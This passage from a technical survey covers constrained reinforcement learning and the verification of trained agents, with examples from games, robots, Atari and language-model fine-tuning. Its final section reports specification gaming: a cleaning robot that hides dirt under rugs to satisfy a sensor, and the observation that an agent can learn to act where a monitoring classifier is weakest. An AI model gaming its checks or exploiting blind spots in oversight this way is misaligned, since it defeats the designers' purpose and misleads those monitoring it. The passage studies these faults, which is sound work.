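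Suppose that in the corridor λ starts at 0, η is 100, and the guard finds the best policy for each λ. The guard is direct at first, so each update adds 100 × (0.1 − 0.05) = 5 to λ. After 41 updates λ is 205, which is above 201.1, and the guard becomes cautious. Its cost falls to 0, so the next update lowers λ to 200 and the guard becomes direct again. From then on the two policies alternate.

Averaged over these later rounds, the guard burns 5% of the time, as the designer wanted. But the final policy is one of the two extremes, so the guard burns either at twice the permitted rate or not at all.

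The multiplier does reach the right penalty. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, for a sufficiently general class of policies, the best value obtainable by varying the multiplier equals the optimal value of the constrained problem. In the corridor, the lowest loss at λ = 201.1 is 21.1. Subtracting the allowance of 0.05 × 201.1 = 10.1 leaves about 11.1, exactly what the coin-tossing guard needs. The learner can therefore compute the best policy's value without having found the policy.

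*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and as much of the rest as possible in the room that connects them. An agent that never randomises always leaves the connecting room by the same door, so in the long run it visits only one of the other two. No fixed weights on the three rooms make the agent prefer a policy that meets both time requirements.

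Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by continuing to update the multipliers after training. The policy receives the current multipliers as an extra input, and the agent trains on many different values of them. In use, the agent acts for a while, updates the multipliers based on how its behavior compares with the requirements, and continues. They prove that the long-run averages then meet the requirements with probability 1, and that the reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size of the updates.

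A guard built this way would alternate between direct and cautious runs. The 5% rate would hold over many runs by a single guard, though players might notice the alternation sooner than they would notice a random choice between the two.

### Oscillation

A neural network has more trouble than this guard because it takes time to respond to a new penalty. While the network adjusts, the multiplier rises too far, and it then stays too high for a while. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats this as a control engineering problem. The ordinary update adds up past violations, which is one of the three parts of a standard industrial controller. The paper adds the other two, which respond to the size of the present violation and how fast it is changing. The multiplier can then start to fall before the cost has fallen to the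 limit.

Researchers are still working on the problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that also estimates disturbances and shows that the earlier updates are special cases of it. *ReLOAD* (2023) addresses the other part of the problem and aims to make the final policy converge, instead of only the average over training.

A constraint can also apply to each state instead of to an average. Each state then has its own multiplier, which a neural network has to estimate. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this makes the oscillation worse. The network may penalise safe states because they lie near dangerous ones, and it may stop penalising dangerous states once the agent no longer visits them. The paper adds a quadratic penalty, which responds to a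 violation immediately, before the multiplier has adjusted.

### Rates that a designer can state

Most of this work concerns safety, but Roy and colleagues used the same method to specify behaviour in general. Their character had to look at a marker and keep off lava.

Limits were hard to choose in practice. If the cost is the total force on a robot's joints, for instance, few people know what number to allow, and some researchers first train an agent without limits to see what range is normal. Roy and colleagues permit only costs that act as labels, equal to 1 at a step where some behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of steps on which the behaviour occurs, so the designer can set the limit as a percentage before training. For example, "look at the marker at least 90% of the time" becomes a limit of 10% on not looking.

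However, the share of runs in which the guard burns can be much larger than the share of steps that end in lava. Suppose the designer allows 1% of the guard's steps to end in lava. The fastest guard within this limit is direct in 70% of runs and cautious in 30%. It burns in 7% of runs and takes 7 actions per run on average, so 1% of its steps end in lava. The cautious runs add many harmless steps, which lowers the rate per step.

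As with the earlier limit on reversals per run, the rate doesn't determine when the behaviour occurs. At the same rate, a character can glance away every tenth step or ignore the marker throughout one match in ten. A designer can handle some of these cases by attaching the cost to the state of a monitor, such as one that detects ten consecutive steps without a look at the marker.

In their main test, a small arena, Roy and colleagues set these limits:

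| Behaviour | Limit |
|---|---|
| Not looking at the marker | at most 10% of steps |
| Off the ground | at most 40% of steps |
| In lava | at most 1% of steps |
| Above the speed limit | at most 1% of steps |
| Below the minimum energy | at most 1% of steps |

The agent's inputs included its rate of each behaviour so far and the time left in the run. Like the state of a monitor, these inputs let the agent act differently when it has nearly used up an allowance.

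When given only one of the five limits, the agent learned to meet it and still reach the goal. Meeting all five together required two changes to the Lagrangian method.

### Normalised multipliers and the bootstrap constraint

The first change deals with limits that take a long time to meet. Roy and colleagues simulated this by requiring that the agent never touch the ground, which is impossible, and switching to a feasible limit after 7.5 million steps. In the meantime, the ordinary multiplier grew without bound. The changes to the policy became increasingly large, and performance collapsed.

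They therefore *normalise* the multipliers. The algorithm adjusts a number zₖ for each limit and computes the weight from it:

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The main reward gets whatever weight is left, λ₀ = 1 − λ₁ − … − λ_K, so all the weights add up to 1. With one limit and a₀ = 0, z₁ = 5 gives the limit a weight of 0.993 and the reward a weight of 0.007. The ratio of the limit's weight to the reward's can still grow as large as necessary. In the corridor, the critical ratio of 201.1 to 1 corresponds to weights of 0.995 and 0.005. With normalised multipliers, the agent's training stayed stable under the impossible demand.

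But normalising leaves little weight for the task when many limits compete. With all five limits in force, the agent learned to stay within them but not to navigate. To reach a policy that did both, it would have had to pass through policies that broke some of the limits, and the multipliers pushed it back towards compliance.

Roy and colleagues solved this by making success a constraint too. The agent had to reach its goal in at least 99% of runs, and the multiplier for this constraint rose while the agent fell short of that rate. Agents trained this way met all the limits and completed the task.

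But success is a sparse signal, because the agent receives it only when it reaches the goal. The *bootstrap constraint* therefore also weights the main reward by the success multiplier whenever that multiplier is larger than λ₀. The main reward includes small rewards for moving closer to the goal, so the agent gets useful feedback at every step. This version learned the task much faster. It is called "bootstrap" because it gets learning started, and once the agent succeeds often enough, the weight can return to λ₀.

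The method also worked in a larger world with buildings, mountains, tunnels and 50 pads that throw the agent into the air. The agent had four limits there, including a lava limit of 0.1%, and had to succeed in 80% of runs. It needed up to 50 million training steps, compared with 10 million in the arena.

This is a marked improvement on the same group's search over fixed penalties, in which none of 343 combinations worked for three rules. That search took about a billion training steps (3 million for each combination), whereas one constrained run with five rules took 10 million. The comparison somewhat favors the constrained method, because each agent in the search trained for less than a third as long and none had the success constraint. Still, a designer with a fixed amount of compute would have little reason to choose the search.

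In the thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Roy concedes that some behaviours may not fit a yes-or-no cost, and that adjusting the multipliers lengthens each training run. But the designer avoids several rounds of rewriting the reward, and Roy recommends constraints as the default way to specify a task. This seems sensible for designers who can say how often they want each behaviour to occur.

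### From game characters to language models

Roger Girgis, the other lead author of the Ubisoft study, later brought the method to large models. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) combines yes-or-no costs and normalised multipliers with GRPO, a common method for fine-tuning language models. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average.

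If the algorithm adds up the reward and the costs before standardising the total, the effective weight of each part is its multiplier times its own standard deviation, divided by that of the total. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its attempts and breaks a rule in 1% of them. The standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.1, so with equal multipliers the task counts five times as much as the rule. Girgis and colleagues standardise each part before adding them, which makes the multipliers the actual weights.

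They tested this on a grid with lava and a battery, where the agent was allowed to commit each type of violation on up to 1% of its steps. Agents trained with the new order learned more steadily and used the 1% they were allowed. With the old order, violations fell close to zero early in training and stayed there. This would hardly be a problem for a safety rule, but it means that the designer's choice of 1% had little effect on the result.

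In a second test, a model with 3 billion parameters planned a car's path in recorded traffic scenes. The designer set a target of 99% for each of three rules: no collisions that were the car's fault, staying on the drivable area, and driving in the right direction. On real scenes, the model trained with the constrained method achieved 95.7%, 92.8% and 98.9%, missing all three targets. Its result for the drivable area was still far better than the 76.5% achieved with fixed weights that the researchers had tuned, which was slightly below the model's 78.9% before this training. A limit in a CMDP guides training but, unlike a shield, cannot stop a trained agent from breaking it.

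The third test is closer to style. Models solved school mathematics problems and had to give short, correct answers in a set format. Girgis and colleagues rewarded brevity and treated correctness and format as constraints. With this method, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, answered 88.7% of questions correctly and used 257 tokens (word fragments) on average. A method with fixed weights shortened answers to 127 tokens, but only 76.8% were correct. An older constrained method answered 89.1% correctly but used 328 tokens.

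### Minimising odd behaviour instead of limiting it

Stating a rate requires knowing a reasonable one. A designer may have no idea how often a character should shake, especially if some shaking helps it play. Ho and colleagues, who wanted to stop agents from shaking and spinning, therefore reversed the roles of reward and cost:

minimise J_C(π) subject to J(π) ≥ V.

Here J_C is the expected cost of odd behaviour and V is the lowest acceptable score. They suggest setting V to 80% of the score an agent achieves without any costs.

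With either form, the guard in the corridor comes from the same range of mixtures. If the designer limits burning to 5% of runs, the guard takes 11.1 actions on average. If the designer instead limits the average to 5 actions and minimizes the risk of burning, the guard burns in 8% of runs. The forms differ in which number the designer supplies, and a games studio probably has a clearer idea of how well a character should play than of how much it should shake.

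Ho and colleagues define the *shaking cost* over the last w horizontal actions, each of which is left, right or pause, and they use w = 8. They count reversals, as the guard's monitor does, and divide by w − 1, the largest possible count. The sequence left, pause, right, left, left, pause, pause, right has three reversals, so its cost is 3/7. Alternating left and right at every step gives 7/7.

The monitor reports a violation at the second reversal in four actions, while the shaking cost rises gradually. The *spinning cost* is 1 each time the agent turns a full circle.

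Their main method, ABC-RL, subtracts the two costs from the reward with a weight of

W · sigmoid((V_avg − V)/h),

where V_avg is the average score over the last ten runs, and the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Suppose the target V is 80 and h is 5. At an average score of 60 the weight is 2% of its maximum W, at 80 it is 50%, and at 90 it is 88%. The agent can therefore learn the game first and clean up its manners later.

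Unlike a multiplier, this weight depends only on recent scores and does not accumulate, so the final score may not settle at V. The designer also has to choose W and h. A second version, AB-CPO, is closer to the Lagrangian method and updates a multiplier when the policy is stable.

In the banana-collecting game, both versions shook and spun far less than an agent without behavioural costs and scored slightly lower. An agent with a fixed weight of 1 almost stopped shaking, but it kept spinning and collected the fewest bananas. Shaking dominated its total cost, so the agent neglected everything else.

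Ho and colleagues also recorded 80 games by eight people. All the agents scored higher than the people. AB-CPO shook about as much as the people did, and both versions spun almost as rarely. These results don't show that a spectator would take the agents for people, since that depends on much more than shaking and spinning.

The method also greatly reduced both behaviours in four other 3D games, but it had trouble with one of them, a water maze. The agent had to find a hidden platform, then return to it each time the game moved the agent elsewhere. It finds the platform by turning and looking around. When the agent's score rose, the penalty weight on spinning rose too, and the agent stopped searching. Its score then fell, and performance fluctuated throughout training.

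The cost is the same for all spinning, though a person who has lost something also looks around. A more precise rule might penalize spinning only after the agent has found the platform once, which requires one extra label and a two-state monitor. Ho and colleagues leave open whether a better definition of the cost would solve the problem.

### Natural movement in robots

Researchers who train walking robots have since used both forms. *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) maximises a style score, which measures similarity to recorded movements, while the robot keeps at least a fraction α of the best task performance. For walking, the score comes from a neural network that learns to distinguish the robot's movements from the recordings.

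The best performance is unknown at the start, so the robot first trains on the task alone. Its result becomes the benchmark, which the algorithm raises whenever the robot does better. This avoids demanding a performance that may be impossible.

In a test of α, a robot arm had to reach a target, and the recorded movement took a wavy path there. With α = 1 the arm did not follow the recording, with α = 0.9 its path became somewhat wavy, and with α = 0.8 it followed the recording fully. α is easy to interpret because it is the share of task performance that the designer requires the arm to keep.

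Fixed weights worked less well for a simulated humanoid that had to climb stairs and cross stepping stones with only recordings of flat-ground walking to imitate. When style made up half the total weight, the humanoid imitated well but couldn't handle the terrain. Wen and colleagues also tried their method on a real four-legged robot, which used 14.5% less mechanical energy than one trained on the task alone and kept its feet in the air longer. Energy use varied widely between runs, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

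A learned network produces the style score in this work, and nobody can tell by inspecting the network which movements it accepts. The score is therefore not a formal specification in the same sense as a shaking cost, and only the task requirement has a simple stated meaning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't separate the useful features of a recording from the harmful ones.

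Other robot studies express style as constraints, as Roy and colleagues did. *ECO* (2026) limits a humanoid's energy use and requires nearly symmetrical movements so that it walks naturally. Adjusting reward weights alone did not bring the energy use within the limit. The study uses only two main constraints because a humanoid seems to have far fewer acceptable ways to walk than a four-legged robot. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) limits jerkiness at every step, with separate limits for the upper and lower body, and reports that a real humanoid walked smoothly on varied terrain.

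*LoComposition* (2026) questions whether designers should prescribe a gait. It uses constraints only for the robot's operating limits and adds an energy term to the objective, from which a suitable gait emerges. Animals also change gait with speed in ways that save energy. The approach suits robots because they use real energy to move. A game character can move without effort unless a designer penalizes movement, which is roughly what the shaking cost does.

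### How much to specify in advance

Guo and colleagues, who train agents on recordings of people, object that designing behavioural costs by hand takes substantial effort. Shaking and spinning each needed its own definition, and the next odd habit will need another. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defends the approach because human behaviour has no clear boundary, but some behaviour is plainly not human. Designers can therefore rule out plainly inhuman behaviour without defining human behaviour. The two positions are compatible, since designers can exclude known faults, but the list may be long, and an agent that avoids everything on it could still look strange in a way nobody thought of.

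Limits also have to be set before training, so changing them means training the agent again. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) instead trains agents that take a style request as an extra input, much as the policies of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues take the multipliers. A designer can then change the style without retraining. The paper reports that agents in the commercial games *Horizon Forbidden West* and *Gran Turismo* followed the requests closely while still doing their main task. However, a designer can't tell from the request alone how often the agent will do what was asked.

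## Checking an agent after training

Constrained training can end with a guard that burns at twice the permitted rate, and a shield is only as good as the model behind it. A designer who wants to know how the finished agent behaves therefore has to check it. This is easier than training, because the policy no longer changes. Four methods are common:

| Method | Needs | Result | Guarantee | Main limit |
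|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic model checking | policy and exact model | probability of a formula | exact for that model | number of reachable states |
| Sampling | policy and simulator | estimate with an error margin | holds with a chosen confidence | rare violations need many runs |
| Bounds on the network | the network's weights and a set of inputs | a range that contains every output | proof, for one decision at a time | many inputs, large networks |
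| Certificate | policy, model and a suitable function | lower bound on a probability | proof for the whole run | finding the function |

Manganaris and colleagues also describe *falsification*, a search for a run that breaks the rule. It is good at finding faults, but failing to find one does not prove that the agent will always follow the rule.

### Exact probabilities from a model

An MDP leaves the choice of action open. Once the policy settles that choice, each state has a single distribution over next states, and the MDP becomes a *Markov chain*:

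P_π(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a).

*Probabilistic model checking* computes the probability that a formula holds in this chain. For example, the direct guard always goes right. Starting at cell 1, it burns only if it lands on cell 2 and then overshoots, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

If a guard can return to a cell, the probability for that cell appears on both sides of an equation. The wavering guard picks left or right with equal chance at cell 2. Let p₂ be the probability that it ends in lava from there. A right move leads to lava with probability 0.1. After a left move, the guard returns to cell 2 with probability 0.901 and otherwise slips onto the coin. Hence p₂ = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.901 × p₂, which gives p₂ ≈ 0.091.

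The same calculation works for style if the chain's states also include the state of a monitor. For example, under the rule that allows at most one reversal in any four consecutive actions, a second left move is always a violation, because the wavering guard never makes more than two right moves between two left moves. From cell 2, the guard breaks the rule with probability 0.5 × 0.901 × 0.5, or about 22.5%.

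*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that checks trained neural networks. It begins at the initial state, runs the network to get an action, adds every state that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. Storm, an established model checker, then analyses the resulting Markov chain. The tool uses only the network's chosen actions, so the number of layers and neurons hardly matters.

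The number of reachable states still limits what can be checked. In the largest tests, an agent had to avoid two obstacles on a grid. On a 10 × 10 grid, the full MDP had 1.08 million states and 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. Storm could check the chain for the trained policy, which had 1 million states but only 29 million transitions because it contained one action per state. On average, the agent's first collision came after 471 steps. An 11 × 11 grid, with 1.77 million reachable states, took about 70 minutes, mostly to build the chain. The check failed on a 12 × 12 grid, which had about 3 million. These counts are the sixth power of the grid's width, so each further row and column adds many states.

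COOL-MC can also handle imprecise inputs. Suppose a sensor cannot distinguish cell 1 from cell 2, but the cautious guard goes right in one and left in the other. The tool allows both actions in both cells and computes the best and worst cases. From cell 2, the probability of reaching lava lies between 0 and 0.1. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) extends model checking to networks that choose their actions at random.

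Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, checked a network that chose doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The network had four layers of 512 neurons. The patient model had 717 states and came from about 17,000 patient records. According to the model checker, the possible survival rates ranged from 63.3% under the worst policy to 87.51% under the best. The network achieved the maximum, which is unsurprising because Gross first trained it to copy an optimal policy and then used a shield that replaced every suboptimal action.

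The check was more useful for showing how the network made its decisions. Gross disconnected one input at a time and recomputed the survival rate. The rate fell most without the fluid dose from the previous four hours. A second test ranked that dose as the most important input in 93.4% of states. The network may therefore have learned to continue or adjust earlier doses instead of responding to the patient's condition, which the survival rate alone would not have revealed.

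COOL-MC accepts only discrete actions and memoryless policies, so if a guard uses the reversal monitor to choose its actions, the model must include the monitor's state. The tool also assumes no formal relation between the model and the agent's training environment, so an exact answer can still be wrong about the real agent if the model leaves something out.

### Estimates from sampled runs

A designer with only a simulator can run the policy many times and count violations. This is *statistical model checking*. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives the number of independent runs needed to estimate a probability within ε, with a chance of at most δ of being further off:

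N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, N is about 18,450. If the direct guard starts at cell 1 and burns in 1,660 of these runs, the estimate is 0.09, and the designer can be 95% confident that the true figure lies between 0.08 and 0.10. The formula doesn't depend on the number of states or the size of the network. But an estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many runs, about 1.8 million here.

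Fewer runs are enough if none of them breaks the rule. If a policy breaks the rule with probability p on each run, the chance of N clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.001 and N = 3,000, this is just under 5%, so 3,000 clean runs show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about one in a thousand. They don't show that it is zero. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about 3 million clean runs.

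The calculation also assumes that the designer tests one policy. If a studio tests 100 versions of a character, each of which breaks the rule once in a thousand runs, about five will pass. The studio should therefore use new runs to retest the version it selects.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2023) applied the same reasoning to STL robustness. After 3,000 runs, a designer can be 95% confident that at least 99.9% of all runs would score no lower than the worst one observed. The rule they checked resembles a style specification. When a collision threatened, their robot had to turn in a prescribed direction, as ships do so that others can predict their movements. Turning the other way would avoid the collision but violate the rule.

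One study first tested a safe controller with random disturbances added to its commands, and then trained an agent to choose the disturbances. This required another test because the disturbances were no longer random. A test's confidence level applies only to the conditions that produced the sample. For example, three thousand simulator runs without a failure are weak evidence of how a guard will behave when players deliberately lure it into a corner.

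Comparing an agent's actions with an expert's, one state at a time, can understate how unsafe the agent is. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives an example from *Frozen Lake*, a game about crossing slippery ice, in which an agent agrees with the expert in every state but one and falls through a hole there. Similarly, the direct and cautious guards in the corridor choose different actions only in cell 2, but from there one burns in 10% of runs and the other never does.

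*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes deep statistical model checking, which uses the network as a black box to choose actions in a formal model. The method runs the model without having to list its states. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) reports a test of this method on a driving task, where the agent had to reach a goal in as few steps as possible without hitting a wall.

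### Bounds on the network's outputs

The previous two methods evaluate the network at individual states. If the guard's position can be any number between 1 and 2, there are infinitely many states to check. *Interval bound propagation* instead passes a range of inputs through the network and computes a range that must contain every output.

Suppose a network has two neurons, h₁ = max(0, 2x) and h₂ = max(0, x + 0.4), and the guard goes right if h₁ − h₂ is positive. For positions x from 1 to 2, h₁ lies between 2 and 4, and h₂ between 1.4 and 2.4. The difference therefore lies between 2 − 2.4 = −0.4 and 4 − 1.4 = 2.6. Because this range includes negative values, these bounds don't prove that the guard always goes right.

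The actual difference is x − 0.4, which is at least 0.6. The bound is loose because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, although these occur at different positions. Splitting the range gives lower bounds of 0.1 for positions from 1 to 1.5 and 0.6 for positions from 1.5 to 2. Both are positive, so the guard goes right throughout.

Splitting takes too much computation when the network has many inputs. Dividing each input into ten pieces makes 100 boxes for two inputs and 10,000 for four, and an Atari screen has 33,600 pixels. The bounds also cover only one decision. To prove something about a whole run, the engineer has to compute every position the guard could reach, bound the network's outputs there, and repeat this for each step, with any looseness in the bounds carrying over to the next step.

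Trained networks are unlikely to be safe for every input, even on fairly simple tasks, as *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, so even a perfect verifier would often report a fault. The paper combines verification with a shield, which then has to run much less often than a shield that checks every step.

### Certificates

A *certificate* is a function that gives each state a number in such a way that checking single steps proves something about whole runs. Suppose a designer claims that an agent reaches its goal, without entering an unsafe state first, with probability at least ρ. The certificate must never be negative, and it must meet three conditions:

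- It is at most 1 in every starting state.
- It is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
- It falls on average by at least some fixed amount at each step, until the agent reaches the goal or the value reaches 1/(1 − ρ).

For the direct guard starting at cell 1, with ρ = 0.9, these values work:

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 (coin) | 4 (lava) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1.1 | 1 | 1.05 | 0 | 10 |
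| Average value after one step | 1.005 | 0.945 | 1 | – | – |

The value starts at 1 and falls by at least 0.05 per step on average. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 10 in at most one run in ten, so the guard burns in at most 10% of runs. The guard can't pace forever either, because the average value would eventually fall below zero. It therefore reaches the coin with probability at least 0.9, and the true figure is 0.91. Proving the false claim that this probability is at least 0.92 would require a lava value of at least 12.5. Cell 2 would then need a value above 1.25 and cell 1 a value above 1.125, which breaks the first condition.

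A *supermartingale* is a quantity that never rises on average, and a *supermartingale certificate* is a function with this property that is used to verify an agent. For continuous environments, one program trains a neural network as the certificate. A second program checks the network on a grid of small boxes and returns the places where it fails as further training data.

High probabilities make this difficult. For ρ = 99.9999%, the certificate has to rise from 1 to a million between the start and the danger zone, and checking such a steep function requires a very fine grid. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the certificate's logarithm, which has to rise only from 0 to about 14, and computes tighter limits on how quickly the network's output can change.

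The policies and certificates in the tests each had three hidden layers of 128 neurons. On four tasks with two-dimensional states, the method proved a success probability of 99.9999% in under three minutes on average. An older method on the same computer never proved more than 99.9%. With three dimensions, the new method reached 99.9999% on one task and 99.99% on another. With four, it proved 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten attempts. The training program also adjusts the policy until a proof succeeds, so the guarantee applies to the adjusted agent. The method therefore suits a designer who wants a safe agent, but not one who wants to check an existing character as it is.

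Researchers have since extended the theory to more kinds of requirement. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) covers lower bounds on the probability of satisfying any LTL formula. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) gives certificates that exist whenever the property holds, for systems with countably many states. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) covers checking certificates while a system runs.

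Reinforcement learning may already supply a suitable function. Many algorithms estimate a *value function* V(s), the expected total reward from state s, discounted by a factor γ per step. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a policy satisfies an LTL formula with probability 1, and does so quickly enough on average, its value function under a suitable reward yields a certificate. When the task is to reach a goal, the reward is 1 for every step spent at the goal, and the certificate is the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), minus V(s).

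If the cautious guard never leaves the coin after reaching it, and γ is 0.9, the gap is 7.13 in cells 0 and 2, 6.77 in cell 1, and 0 on the coin. The gap falls by at least 0.32 per step on average, which proves that the guard reaches the coin with probability 1. For the direct guard, the gap in the lava is 10 and never falls, so the check correctly fails.

Abate and colleagues tested this on a slippery 20 × 20 grid with eight formulas, each with one policy that satisfied it with probability 1 and one that did not. The check accepted all eight good policies and rejected all eight bad ones, including one that satisfied its formula with probability 0.83. PRISM, another model checker, confirmed the results. But the researchers computed the value functions exactly, which is possible only in a small environment. A neural network would only approximate them, and a small error can break the requirement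 that the value falls at every step. The researchers leave neural networks and continuous environments to future work.

### The Atari study of 2021

Most video games have no formal model, only a program that runs them, so Giacobbe and colleagues worked with the program alone. An Atari game is deterministic once it has started, so a deterministic agent produces exactly one trace from each starting state. They created 30 starting states per game by letting between 0 and 29 idle steps pass before the agent took over. They followed every trace to its end, so the result is exact for those 30 states.

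They wrote 43 properties and computed the labels from the number of lives, the score and the pixels on the screen. In *Assault*, for example, a coloured bar shows when the player's gun is about to overheat. Labels based on pixels took the most work and were the most likely to contain mistakes.

The study tested seven agents, trained with five methods dating from 2015 to 2018, against 43 properties. In 72 of the 301 analyses, the agent kept the property in all 30 runs. Only 4 properties were safe with all seven agents, while 24 were broken by every agent. The paper concludes that most agents satisfy most properties most of the time, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that no agent reached a safety score of 50%.

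Agents with higher rewards also tended to be safer, with a correlation of 0.69, so reward statistically accounted for slightly less than half of the variation in safety. In most analyses, an agent satisfied a property in all 30 runs or in none. Giacobbe and colleagues take this as a sign that the properties are robust to chance. It could also mean that up to 29 idle steps don't change a game much. Other common test settings repeat the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the time, which allows far too many traces to list.

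Several of the properties concern good play, not harm. One rule for *Bowling* forbids missing every pin, and another forbids any throw that is not a strike. A rule for the basketball game *Double Dunk* forbids walking out of bounds. Giacobbe and colleagues call their choice of properties highly subjective, and say that a highly reliable agent should satisfy all of them at all times. A designer who wants a believable bowler would have to drop the second *Bowling* rule, since people don't bowl a strike every time.

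### Looking five steps ahead

Giacobbe and colleagues then added a shield that uses the game program as its model. Before each action, the shield simulates the next five steps. If the agent's choice leads to a violation, the shield tries other sequences of actions and picks the action the agent prefers most among those with a safe continuation. If it finds none, it lets the agent take the action it originally chose. Because the shield looks only five steps ahead, it can't guarantee safety beyond that.

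They tested the shield on two of the agents, DQN and IQN. Without further training, both then satisfied all the *shallow* properties, which an agent can always satisfy by changing its actions within the last ten frames before a violation. Not overheating the gun is one of these, because the agent only has to stop firing.

The shield could not enforce rules that require more foresight. In *Bowling*, the agent releases the ball hundreds of frames before it misses the pins. Atari games have up to 18 actions, so there can be 18⁵, or about 1.9 million, five-step sequences, and each further step multiplies that number by 18. The shield usually searches far fewer because it tries the agent's own choice first. With the shield on, DQN still broke 26 of the 43 properties in every run, and IQN broke 21. The shielded agents' scores were only marginally higher on average, which may explain why training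 for reward had not removed the violations.

### Atari agents since 2021

Gross and colleagues included two Atari games in their tests of COOL-MC. For a trained agent in *James Bond*, they computed a probability of 0.23 that the run would end within 15 steps, using a chain of 159,744 states. This probability is exact, which the 2021 study did not provide, but it covers only a very short stretch of play.

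*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) introduced a shield that replaces the game program with a *world model*, a neural network that learns to predict what happens next. A follow-up, *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023), used labels from the 2021 study in five games. Before each action, its shield simulates 512 possible futures and estimates whether each stays safe for 30 steps. If fewer than 99% do, a second policy, trained only to avoid violations, takes over. Sampling avoids the exponential search, so this shield can look further ahead and also works during training.

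With the shield, total violations over 10 million training steps fell from 427,476 to 10,936 in *Kung-Fu Master* and from 877,499 to 66,248 in *Double Dunk*. In *Enduro*, a racing game, they fell only from 167,933 to 132,147, and two older agents without a shield did better. The best scores were about the same or higher in all five games, but each agent had only one training run per game. Even in *Kung-Fu Master*, the shielded agent broke a rule about once every 900 steps. These totals include the early part of training, when the world model was still poor, so they do not show how often the finished agents break the rules.

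## Where specifications come from and how they go wrong

A guard that has been proven to satisfy a formula can still do something nobody wanted if the formula or its labels are wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of checks on language-model agents, warns that a model checker working from the wrong formula may find no violation in an unsafe plan.

### Clean results for bad behaviour

The simplest fault is a label that fails to detect the danger. Suppose a camera recognises four out of five falls into the lava. The direct guard, which always goes right, burns in 10% of runs, but the monitor counts only 8%, so the guard meets a limit of 8%. Training can make this worse, because a guard trained to avoid violations would have no reason to keep out of a second lava pit that the camera never recognised.

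In *Perfect Observability is a Myth*, Verma, Shah and colleagues (2021) found that an agent adapted to the quality of its labels. The agent had to cross a 6 × 6 grid through either the top-right or the bottom-left corner. Image classifiers detected whether it was in a corner, and it lost some reward when their confidence was below 90%. The bottom-left classifier's confidence never exceeded 87%, so the agent went through the top-right corner, although the formula allowed either. The researchers wanted this effect because it led the agent to act where they could observe it. If the label marked something forbidden and there were no such penalty, the agent would instead have an incentive to act where the classifier works worst.

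A formula can also be true only because its trigger never occurs. "Whenever the alarm rings, the guard goes left next", or G(alarm → X left), is true of every trace in which no alarm rings, so three thousand clean runs without an alarm are no evidence that the guard responds to one. An engineer can test for this by replacing the response with false. If G(alarm → false) also holds in every run, the alarm never rang. In reinforcement learning, the agent's own actions may determine whether the trigger occurs. For example, the direct guard obeys the no-reversal rule only because it never goes left.

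Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, describe a case that is easier to overlook. A real requirement permitted manual override of a system except under two conditions, e and h. A language model translated it as

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p),

where a means that a certain automatic mode is active and p that override is permitted. If e or h is true, the left side is false, so the implication is true whatever p is. The formula therefore places no restriction on the cases the exception is about. Adding G((e ∨ h) → ¬p) would fix that. Six language models translated this requirement correctly in only 17% of attempts.

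Sometimes an agent meets a requirement as written but defeats its purpose. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a robot in a 5 × 5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin, one patch at a time, or cover it with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty. An agent trained on this count scored 23 out of a possible 24, but it covered two patches with rugs and delivered no dirt to the bin.

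Osei then penalised the robot for covering dirt and for ending a run with dirt still on board. In this grid, the robot can make a patch disappear from the sensor's view only by delivering it, covering it or carrying it, so

patches gone according to the sensor = patches delivered + penalised events.

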